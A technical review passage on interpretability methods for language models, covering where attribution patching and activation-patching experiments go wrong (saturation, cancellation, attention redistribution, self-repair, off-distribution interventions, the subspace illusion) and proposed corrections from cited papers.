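An attribution patching score predicts how one target will respond when a researcher changes one source by a given amount on a given prompt. If the backward pass used stop-gradients, an experiment to check the score has to hold fixed the units where gradients were stopped. Otherwise, a mismatch could come from using two different definitions of influence rather than from an error in the estimate.

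Scores that divide credit among sources are harder to relate to the result of an experiment. Chen and colleagues say that Unpack describes what the model computed, not what it would compute after a perturbation. Removing a source that supplied 30% of a neuron's input could leave the neuron's activation unchanged if other units compensate, or switch the neuron off if its input was barely above the threshold.

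Scores also don't generally predict what happens when several units change together. With attribution patching, the estimates for neurons in the same layer add up to the estimate for changing them all, but the real effects may interact. Adding estimates from different layers counts some routes twice. For example, with exact averaging, A's effect on C is 0.2 and B's is −1.0, but the 0.2 already includes the −1.0 that passes through B.

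Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses and ordinary activation patching to check the highest-ranked ones. Checking a unit that wrongly scores high takes one extra run, but an important unit that wrongly scores near zero may never be checked.

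## Where backward attribution goes wrong and how to correct it

Most of the known errors in attribution patching make an influential unit look unimportant. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many of these misses to two causes: saturation, where a unit sits on a flat part of a nonlinear function, and cancellation, where a source's direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. Their improved method, AtP*, has a fix for each. Later work has described further problems in attention and in the network beyond the source. Nearly all the tests measure effects on the model's output. The same mechanisms apply when the target is a neuron, but the tests don't show how often they matter there.

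### Saturation

In the small network, B is off at A = 0.2, so attribution patching finds no influence of A on B and overstates A's effect on C. Its estimate of B's effect on C is correct, so the map includes the link from B to C but not the one from A to B.

You can check the estimate with little compute by repeating the calculation from the other prompt. At A = 1.0 the slope of B is 2, so the estimate for lowering A to 0.2 is −1.6. If B responded linearly, the estimates from the two prompts would be equal and opposite. Here they are 0 and −1.6, so the response must bend in between. The check misses such bends when the response is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

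The activation functions in language models are smoother than B's, but they cause the same problem. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. Suppose a neuron's input is −3 on the original prompt and 2 on the contrasting one. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the estimated change in the neuron's activation is 5 × (−0.012) = −0.06, but the activation actually rises by 1.96.

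Researchers knew about saturation before transformers existed. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) brightened images step by step from black and found that an image classifier's output and intermediate-layer activations levelled off. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives an example similar to the small network. An input x produces y = 2x, and the output equals y up to a ceiling of 1. At x = 1, the gradient times the activation gives y a score of zero, although the output depends entirely on y. Conductance, which adds up the contributions as x rises from zero, gives y a score of 1. In the hand-built networks of *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020), gradient times input gave every input a score of zero once the units were almost fully saturated.

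One remedy for saturation is to average gradients over several points, as conductance does. Another is to calculate the saturated step exactly and use gradients only for what comes after it.

### Saturated attention

A head computes a score for each position from a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one position already has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score have almost no effect. Suppose the position has a weight of 0.999, and patching its key lowers its score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.009, but it falls by 0.95, to 0.047.

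AtP* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and multiplies the resulting change in each weight by the gradient at that weight:

estimated effect = sum over positions k of (new weight on k − old weight on k) × ∂T/∂(weight on k)

where T is the target. For queries, the recomputation combines the contrasting prompt's queries with the original prompt's keys, which costs about as much as running the attention layers once. Keys are harder because patching one key changes the weights for every later query, so the obvious calculation grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut. Changing one position's score leaves the ratios between all the other weights unchanged, so the new weight at that position determines the rest. That weight is easy to find, because its log-odds change by exactly as much as the score does (in the example, from 7 to −3).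 Correcting every query and key this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

A test of the fix on Pythia-12B used a pair of prompts about cities and their countries, one with Barcelona and one with Beijing. Ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys that had large effects on the output. Patching many of these changed the attention weights substantially, as would be expected if saturation were the cause. Recomputing the softmax corrected most of these low rankings.

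The fix works when the source is a query or a key. For an MLP neuron several layers earlier, the backward pass still replaces the softmax with its local slope. Extending the fix to such sources would require computing how each one changes every later query and key, then recomputing the attention weights separately for each source.

### Cancellation

In the small network, A's direct effect on C is 1.2 and its effect through B is −1.0, so its total effect is 0.2. If an estimate gets the direct effect right but overstates the effect through B by a fifth, the estimated total is zero and A's influence on C disappears from the map. This happens even though an error of 0.2 would hardly matter in either effect alone.

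Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once for each layer of the model. Each time, it blocks the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream, which amounts to holding the contribution fixed. It then combines the estimates, ignoring their signs:

score = (sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|) / (L − 1)

where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the source's own layer always gives zero.

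Suppose A and B are in different layers of a 12-layer model. Blocking B's layer leaves only A's direct effect, so the estimate is 1.2. Blocking A's own layer gives zero, and blocking any of the other ten leaves the mistaken total of zero. A's score is therefore 1.2/11, or about 0.11. This is below the true effect of 0.2, but it ranks A above neurons that do nothing, so a researcher is more likely to check A.

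GradDrop needs L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the code reuses intermediate results. Its scores have no sign and mix several sets of routes, so they are unsuitable for an influence matrix. The estimates from the separate passes could be more useful there if they keep their signs. If blocking a layer changes the estimate a lot, that layer carries an important route, and the direction of the change shows whether the route raises or lowers the target.

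The evidence that cancellation happens in real models comes from a few neurons. On the city prompts, Kramár and colleagues highlighted three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had ranked far too low and GradDrop ranked higher. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so the indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. Among units with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio can't show whether indirect routes opposed each other, though that could explain why attribution patching missed it.

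Cancellation also depends on the prompt. A neuron whose effects cancel on one pair of prompts may have a clear effect on another, so averaging the absolute estimates over many pairs reduces the error that GradDrop is meant to correct. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They also give a statistical bound on the size of any effects that AtP* misses.

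### Softmax redistribution

Attention can hide influence even when no weight is close to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions. A head attends to them with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores.

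The gradient is also zero. If s_j is the weight on position j and g_j is the target's gradient with respect to that weight, then the gradient with respect to the position's score is

s_j × sum over other positions k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

Raising one score increases that position's weight and decreases the others. When all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, the effects of these changes on the target cancel. In the example, the gradient at the first weight is 1, but the gradient at the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Backward attribution then gives neurons no credit for influencing the target through that score.

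The zero is technically correct for a change to one score. Because of redundancy, actually patching that score would also show no effect. Edin and colleagues developed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together.

GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. For example, if the three weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient at the first score is about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07. The third position, whose value differs from the other two, now counts for more, so the same formula gives a gradient of about 0.03 (or half that, if the code also divides by the temperature). GIM also freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient wherever two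 quantities are multiplied. It applies this halving in gated MLPs, as RelP does, and also in attention, where queries are multiplied by keys and weights by values.

Edin and colleagues found redistribution among the most important attention weights on every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. GIM's gradients matched the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did. On the *MIB* benchmark, GIM had the highest average score on a measure that uses the signs of the estimates. On another measure, for which the researchers ignored the signs, it scored about the same as EAP-IG.

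The temperature change seems to contribute less to these results than its prominence suggests. Edin and colleagues switched off each part of GIM in turn and ranked input words by their importance to the answer. They then measured how far the prediction fell without the highest-ranked words. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2 2B, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without frozen normalization, and 0.09 without halving. Most of the other models and datasets showed a similar pattern.

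A more basic limitation for mapping individual influences is that GIM assumes any perturbation will affect all the interacting scores, which Edin and colleagues acknowledge is naive. The joint effect may be the right quantity for a source that changes the query, since it can shift every score at once. But GIM will tend to overstate the effect of a neuron that changes only one key, because that shifts only one score.

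### Curvature in the rest of the network

Instead of correcting one operation at a time, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate the largest part of the error directly. Write δ for the change in the source. The true effect minus the attribution patching estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the target with respect to the source. If the source is a single neuron, the first part is just ½ δ² T″, the second term of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching cuts short. The remainder shrinks with the cube of δ if the network is smooth enough.

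This gives a correction and a warning sign:

corrected estimate = δ · gradient + ½ δᵀHδ

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |attribution patching estimate|

A score of 0.1 means the missing term is a tenth the size of the estimate. At a score of 1, the two are the same size, so adding the missing term could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

The calculation never needs the whole Hessian:

1. Run the model forward and then backward to get the gradient, keeping a record of the operations that produced it.
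2. Multiply the gradient by δ, and run backward again through that product. The result is the vector Hδ.
3. Multiply this by δ again and halve the result.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each. Their bound on the remaining error falls with K².

The GELU neuron whose input rises from −3 to 2 shows why the steps matter:

| Method | Predicted change in activation |
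|---|---|
| Gradient at −3 | −0.06 |
| Gradient with one-step correction | −0.45 |
| Gradients at the start of five steps | 1.40 |
| Five steps with correction | 1.97 |
| True change | 1.96 |

The one-step correction makes the estimate worse because the function curves slightly downward at −3 and the correction extrapolates that curve. The reliability score of 6.5 does flag the problem. In the small network, the score would miss it, because B's response to A consists of two straight lines and so has a second derivative of zero at A = 0.2. The reliability score for A's effect on C is also zero, which marks the estimate of 1.2 as perfectly reliable.

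#### Results on real models

Zhang and Wang tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, using the log-probability of the correct next token as the target. They took the five units with the largest true effects and averaged the errors in their estimates, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results for sentences like the one about Mary and John and for factual prompts:

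| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On Pythia-410M, the change in activations was too large for a single step, and the correction overshot as it did for the GELU neuron. Using five steps brought the error back to slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

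The errors on the factual prompts are harder to explain, because path averaging should match an ordinary patch exactly if it uses enough points. With ten points on Gemma-2-2B's factual prompts, path averaging still had an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction's 40.66%. On Pythia-410M's name sentences, its error was 17.26% with ten points and 18.77% with roughly four times the compute. The response along these paths may have very sharp bends. It is also possible that the patching experiment and the estimates measured slightly different changes, since two different methods agree with each other but not with patching.

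The correction does recover some units that attribution patching misses. On the name sentences, the 12th head in GPT-2 small's fifth layer (L4H11, counting from zero) ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised the head to 12th.

The reliability score is a useful but crude warning sign. Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all the units, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

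The compute required is a bigger obstacle. The correction needs separate passes for each source, and Zhang and Wang count its compute per head and per prompt. This gives up the main advantage of working backward. For most entries in an influence matrix, it would be simpler to run the patch.

Zhang and Wang suggest saving compute by correcting only the units with high reliability scores. They report that this captured 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. However, the score contains the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so calculating it exactly already does the work of that correction and can save only the additional steps. In a follow-up method, Guided-AP, they and a colleague instead learn the errors from a few exact patches.

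#### Which nonlinearity causes the error

Correcting with the curvature of the source neuron's own activation function requires no extra passes, but Zhang and Wang found that it gave errors above 750%. They compared this local curvature with the curvature of the whole network for neurons measured before their nonlinearity. Across three model families, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. They conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the source, and that AtP* and GIM fall short because they correct only local effects.

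The chain rule shows how the two kinds of curvature are related. If z is the neuron's input and f(z) its activation, the second derivative of the target with respect to z is

T″ × f′(z)² + T′ × f″(z)

where T′ and T″ are the target's first and second derivatives with respect to the activation. The first term comes from the rest of the network and the second from the neuron's own nonlinearity. The local correction that Zhang and Wang tested is ½ f″(z) δ². This leaves out the first term, as they intended, but it also leaves out the factor T′ in the second. Since T′ varies between neurons in both size and sign, the omission could account for some of the mismatch.

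Another of their results complicates the conclusion. The one-step correction reduced the error by 56 to 67% for neurons measured before their nonlinearity but by only 2 to 7% for neurons measured after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so if it caused most of the error, the correction should have helped in both. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gains to the response being nearly linear once the neuron's own nonlinearity is excluded. For single MLP neurons, the local nonlinearity may well be the main problem, and using the activation as the source avoids it without extra computation. Kramár and colleagues had already made this choice in 2024 for the same reason. Attention heads are larger units and change the residual stream more, so downstream curvature probably matters more for them.

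Zhang and Wang also report that GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Its error was 30.56% for Llama-3.1-8B on the name sentences. Their test compares each score with the effect of patching one unit, whereas Edin and colleagues built GIM to estimate joint effects and judged it by how well the selected circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. GIM may therefore still be good for finding circuits, but its scores are a poor substitute for the measured effects in an influence matrix.

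### Choosing the path for averaged gradients

EAP-IG averages gradients along a straight line between the two prompts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one connection in GPT-2 small and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of this line, so points there add almost nothing to the average. EAP-GP tries to avoid these stretches by using the model's gradients to choose the path.

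Write x for the current activations and G(x) for the output they produce. The method starts at the original activations and repeats one step:

d = gradient with respect to x of ‖G(x) − G(contrasting activations)‖²

next x = x − d / ‖d‖

Each step moves x in the direction that most quickly brings the output closer to the contrasting output. EAP-GP then scores connections as EAP-IG does, but averages the gradient over the points along this path.

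With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's connections removed, EAP-GP's circuit for the name sentences kept 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG's and 56.9% for plain EAP's. On the task of completing a later year, all three kept more than 96%. EAP-GP took 232 seconds on the name sentences, and EAP-IG took 50.

These results support using EAP-GP to rank connections for a circuit, but they don't show that its scores are closer to the effect of changing one source. If the target doesn't respond during part of a change, an accurate average has to include the zero gradients from that part. EAP-GP also lacks the guarantee that makes integrated gradients exact, because it multiplies the straight-line change in the source by an average of gradients from a different path. The step rule doesn't ensure that this path ends at the contrasting activations, since different activations can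 produce nearly the same output. A numerical average normally becomes more accurate with more points, but EAP-GP worked well with four or five, and its circuits sometimes got worse with more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the path becomes unstable near its end.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that path averaging reduces saturation but that its results still depend on the path and the baseline. A function from *IG2* (2024) makes the dependence on the path easy to see:

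y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1)

Suppose both inputs rise from 0 to 3, so y also rises from 0 to 3. On a straight path, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero throughout and x₁ gets all the credit. If x₂ rises first, it raises y from 0 to 2, and x₁ then raises y from 2 to 3.

| Path | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise together | 3 | 0 |
| x₂ rises first, then x₁ | 1 | 2 |

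Both answers add up to the true change, and the function doesn't determine which is correct. If x₁ and x₂ were neurons in the same layer, the choice of path would determine whether x₂ appeared in the map. This ambiguity arises only when several units change together, because a single neuron changed alone has only one path between its two values and therefore only one possible average.

Small details of the network can also change the attribution scores. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* found that integrated gradients gave different scores for three networks that computed almost the same function. Two models can agree on all real inputs and still differ at the blended points along the integration path, which real text may never produce.

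The baseline matters even for a single neuron. On the contrasting prompt, A's exact path-averaged score for C is positive with a baseline of zero and negative with a baseline of A's mean, just as zero and mean ablation gave opposite results. A backward score can therefore agree with a forward experiment only if both use the same baseline.

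## Where forward perturbation goes wrong and how to detect it

A perturbation measures what the model does after a real change, so it avoids the approximation errors of gradients. But removing an important source sometimes changes nothing, and a large effect sometimes occurs because the perturbation put the model in a state it never normally enters, or because it acted through a connection that does nothing useful.

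### Redundant sources

Suppose two sources, P and Q, drive a target D:

D = min(1, P + Q)

On a prompt where P and Q are both 1, D is also 1. Removing either one leaves D at 1 because the other is enough by itself, but removing both takes D to 0. A researcher who removes one source at a time would measure zero effect for each, even though D depends entirely on the two of them. The gradients are also zero, because D stays flat until P + Q falls below 1.

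Conmy and colleagues built this function into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. ACDC and the two other search methods they tested failed to identify both inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that copying each input's activation into a prompt where both inputs are off would reveal it.

A more general check is to change the sources together and compare the result with their separate effects:

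interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing P − effect of changing Q

Here the interaction is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. If D needed both sources, removing either one or both would lower it by 1, and the interaction would be +1. If the effects were additive, the interaction would be 0.

Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 small's MLP neurons at one position form about 680 million pairs and more than 8 trillion groups of three. Neurons with similar output vectors are a sensible place to start because they send later layers nearly the same signal.

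Few experiments measure such interactions on internal targets. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes one in a model trained on single-cell data. Removing two related features changed later features by less than the sum of their separate effects. The median "redundancy ratio", presumably the joint effect divided by that sum, was 0.74 across 20 pairs, and the overlap grew with groups of three. Adding the effects of single removals therefore counted shared influence twice, whereas single removals of P and Q hide shared influence because their joint effect exceeds the sum.

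### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, divide an effect among sources that act together. The researcher removes the sources one at a time in a random order, without putting any back, and records how far the target falls at each step. A source's Shapley value is the average drop when it is removed, taken over all possible orders. With P and Q, whichever source goes first, the first removal changes nothing and the second lowers D by 1, so each source gets ½.

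According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), this is the only way to divide credit that satisfies four conditions. Two of them are that the values add up to the effect of removing everything and that a source that never makes a difference gets zero.

But a Shapley value doesn't show how the sources combine. P and Q would also get ½ each if D were their average, although removing either one would then lower D by ½. The single-source effect is therefore worth storing next to the Shapley value. If a source's single-source effect is much smaller than its Shapley value, another source probably compensates when it is removed.

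An exact calculation for N units takes 2^N runs, or about a million for 20 units. Sampling random orders takes fewer runs, but each order still needs one run per source. A hundred orders of GPT-2 small's neurons at one position would take 3.7 million runs on a single prompt.

Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) ignores the part of each order in which fewer than half of the attention heads remain, which also avoids measuring effects in a badly damaged model. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) looks only for the most important neurons and stops sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside that group. This made the calculation nearly ten times faster.

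### Self-repair

When a researcher ablates a unit in a trained model, later units often change in ways that partly offset the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this using factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each later layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction.

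In the paper's examples, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the others barely changed. Several later MLPs that had been lowering the same logit now lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off, so dropout does not explain the compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

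self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When Rushing and Nanda ablated attention heads, they found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's own contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalization, because removing a head tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream and normalization then scales up what remains. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that normally erase earlier outputs, and these sets differ between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

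The same thing happens in the small network when A falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The direct connection alone would lower C by 1.2, but C falls by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 1.0. This happens because B had been lowering C by 1 and stopped when A fell, not because another unit switched on to compensate.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that in self-repair, the units that seem to compensate were generally already opposing the ablated unit, and the ablation only reduces their opposition.

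They tested this in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

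#### The dose scale

Instead of deleting the core, the researchers moved it along a signed scale. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then a dose of λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its original value, at −1 it takes the partner's value, and at 0 its value is halfway between them.

Every ordinary ablation applies some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron is at 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past a full swap. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average, but the dose becomes extreme when the two activations are nearly equal, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments.

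#### The nested intervention

To find what a later unit r contributes at a given dose, the researchers put one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ on the first statement and record the margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record r's activation there.
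3. Return to the first statement with the core still at λ, give r the recorded activation, and measure the margin again.
4. Subtract the second margin from the first.

A positive result means that r supports the right verdict in the altered model, and a negative one means that r opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, the results are close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly r's contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

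Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of the Gemma model is a counterweight. On true statements, its fitted effect on the margin is −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose. It lowers the margin by 1.06 in the intact model (λ = 1) and by 0.33 at λ = 0, and raises it by 0.40 at a full swap (λ = −1). In a study that compared only the intact model with a deletion, this neuron would appear to start helping, because it lowers the margin by less after the deletion, although its response is gradual throughout.

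#### How well the line fits

Among 81 downstream units (mostly MLP neurons, with some directions in MLP and attention outputs), 68 had slopes clearly different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues describe the 68 as following the linear law, but their criterion tested only whether the slope was nonzero, not whether the response was linear.

A separate experiment gives better evidence on the shape of the response. The researchers fitted lines to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). Straight-line interpolation between neighbouring measurements fitted about four times better, and a quadratic about six times better. The response is therefore smooth and nearly linear, with a slight but measurable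 bend. Beyond a full swap, it levels off and the line no longer applies.

The researchers also calculated how closely each unit's input weights align with the core's output vector, compared with 2,000 random inputs in the same layer. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope γ, depending on the model. It doesn't predict the sign of γ, and it leaves out effects that pass through attention patterns. It also correlated about as well with the unit's contribution in the intact model, so it may not be specific to the slope.

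A second test used GPT-2 small and the sentences about names, with two heads that copy the right name as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the core could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One exception had a curved response because another head between it and the core was free to change. When the researchers also held that head fixed, the response became nearly straight.

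#### Standing counterweights or dormant backups

If the same ablation is a different dose on every prompt, even a regular response to dose will look noisy. This could explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found, but the dose experiments don't show how much, because they mainly cover one true-or-false task at one answer position and don't include ordinary text. The downstream units were also chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. γ measures a unit's effect on the verdict, not the change in its activation. The results are good evidence for standing counterweights in these cases, but they don't rule out a mixture of mechanisms in general.

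*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes compensation in GPT-2 small differently, with backup heads that are dormant until the main heads are ablated. Ablating the three main heads that copy the right name changes the logit margin by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

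The two descriptions may be compatible. A head whose line is 0.1 − 0.1λ contributes nothing in the intact model (λ = +1) and 0.1 at a dose of λ = 0. With only those two measurements, it would look like a dormant backup. A real switch would stay flat near λ = +1 and respond only after the core had changed by some minimum amount. Telling a linear head from a switch therefore requires measurements at several doses within the natural range.

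Gong and colleagues find the compensating units by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They rank candidates by how much the size of the effect increases, which takes about two runs per candidate. This ranking scored 0.941 at placing the known backups above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score from the intact model alone was 0.665. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage gave 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. The same comparison using AtP* estimates scored 0.938.

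*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whole circuits for backups by removing a circuit's edges and running the search again. It found no strong, compact backup in any of four models, though this method could miss a backup spread over many weak edges.

For an influence map, the simplest check is to repeat the perturbation with the later units frozen. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, some of the later units are offsetting the source's direct effect. The researcher can find which ones by freezing the units that changed in the forward run, one group at a time. The small total effect is still correct, but it doesn't mean that the model makes no use of the source.

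### Activations the model never produces

Suppose A normally stays between 0 and 1, so C is never negative and a new unit, E = max(0, −C), is always off on real text. If strong noise pushes A to 5, B becomes 9, C becomes −1.5 and E switches on. The resulting map shows A exciting E, although this never happens when the network runs normally.

Zeroing can have similar effects. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it. Only the final normalization can compensate for the loss of this head.

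Using real activations reduces the risk of creating a combination that never occurs in the model, but doesn't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) gives an example with two coordinates whose joint values always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) into the point (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though each value is normal by itself.

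Some unnatural states are harmless because the directions in which they differ from normal states don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a state is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that never affects the output could still alter a neuron halfway through the model, which would matter in a map of internal influence.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests which checks work by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off, so they knew which interventions produced the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

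On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance from an altered activation to the nearest normal one failed to detect interventions that relied on a hidden pathway. Its detection scores were 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. These interventions were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the others.

Checking downstream activity worked better. Liu and Chen recorded each later MLP neuron's range on normal prompts with the same answer, then repeated the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range. If much of the effect disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Researchers can use the same test with an internal target by keeping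 the neurons between source and target within their ranges.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring, but the test can't reliably detect unusual combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of intervention on subject-verb agreement. For that intervention, the researchers trained a direction while excluding the directions the model was most likely to use.

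### Small changes on a plateau

Perturbations can also be too small. Slightly changing the residual stream in an early layer often has little effect on later layers, a phenomenon called an activation plateau. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. A weak perturbation could therefore make distant targets look independent of the source.

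*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output stayed nearly constant over most of the distance and changed sharply at a boundary. Randomly initialized models showed no such stable regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, but hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the way. A perturbation can therefore change many internal units while the output stays nearly constant.

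Increasing a perturbation in steps reveals a plateau, a range over which it has little effect on later activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved GPT-2 activations step by step towards a random one and recorded when the change in layer 11 passed a fixed threshold. For an influence map, the researcher can similarly record the smallest change in the source that moves each target. If that change is larger than any the source undergoes on real text, the influence has no practical importance.

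### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch a direction that combines many neurons, because a concept may not match any single one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can produce a convincing but misleading result. The example is a network with three hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Value for input x | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x | 0 |
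| h₂ | 0 | 2 |
| h₃ | x | 1 |

The output is x, which comes entirely through h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but its value never changes.

Now suppose we patch the direction that weights h₁ and h₂ equally, copying its value from an input of 3 into an input of 1. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 higher for the input of 3, and the patch splits this difference equally between the two neurons. So h₁ rises from 1 to 2, h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and the output rises from 1 to 3. The patch has used variation in h₁, the disconnected neuron, to activate h₂, the dormant one. But because patching h₃ would change the output in the same way, the direction wrongly appears to carry the input's value to the output.

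Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into a part that affects the output of later weights and a part that doesn't, then patching only the first. In the example, the first part is h₂, which is 0 on both inputs, so patching it has no effect. They also recommend comparing how much each part varies across examples.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They blamed the cases found in real models on the training and evaluation procedures. Liu and Chen's results support parts of both positions. When they trained directions in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Without planted pathways, they found few such cases outside Qwen.

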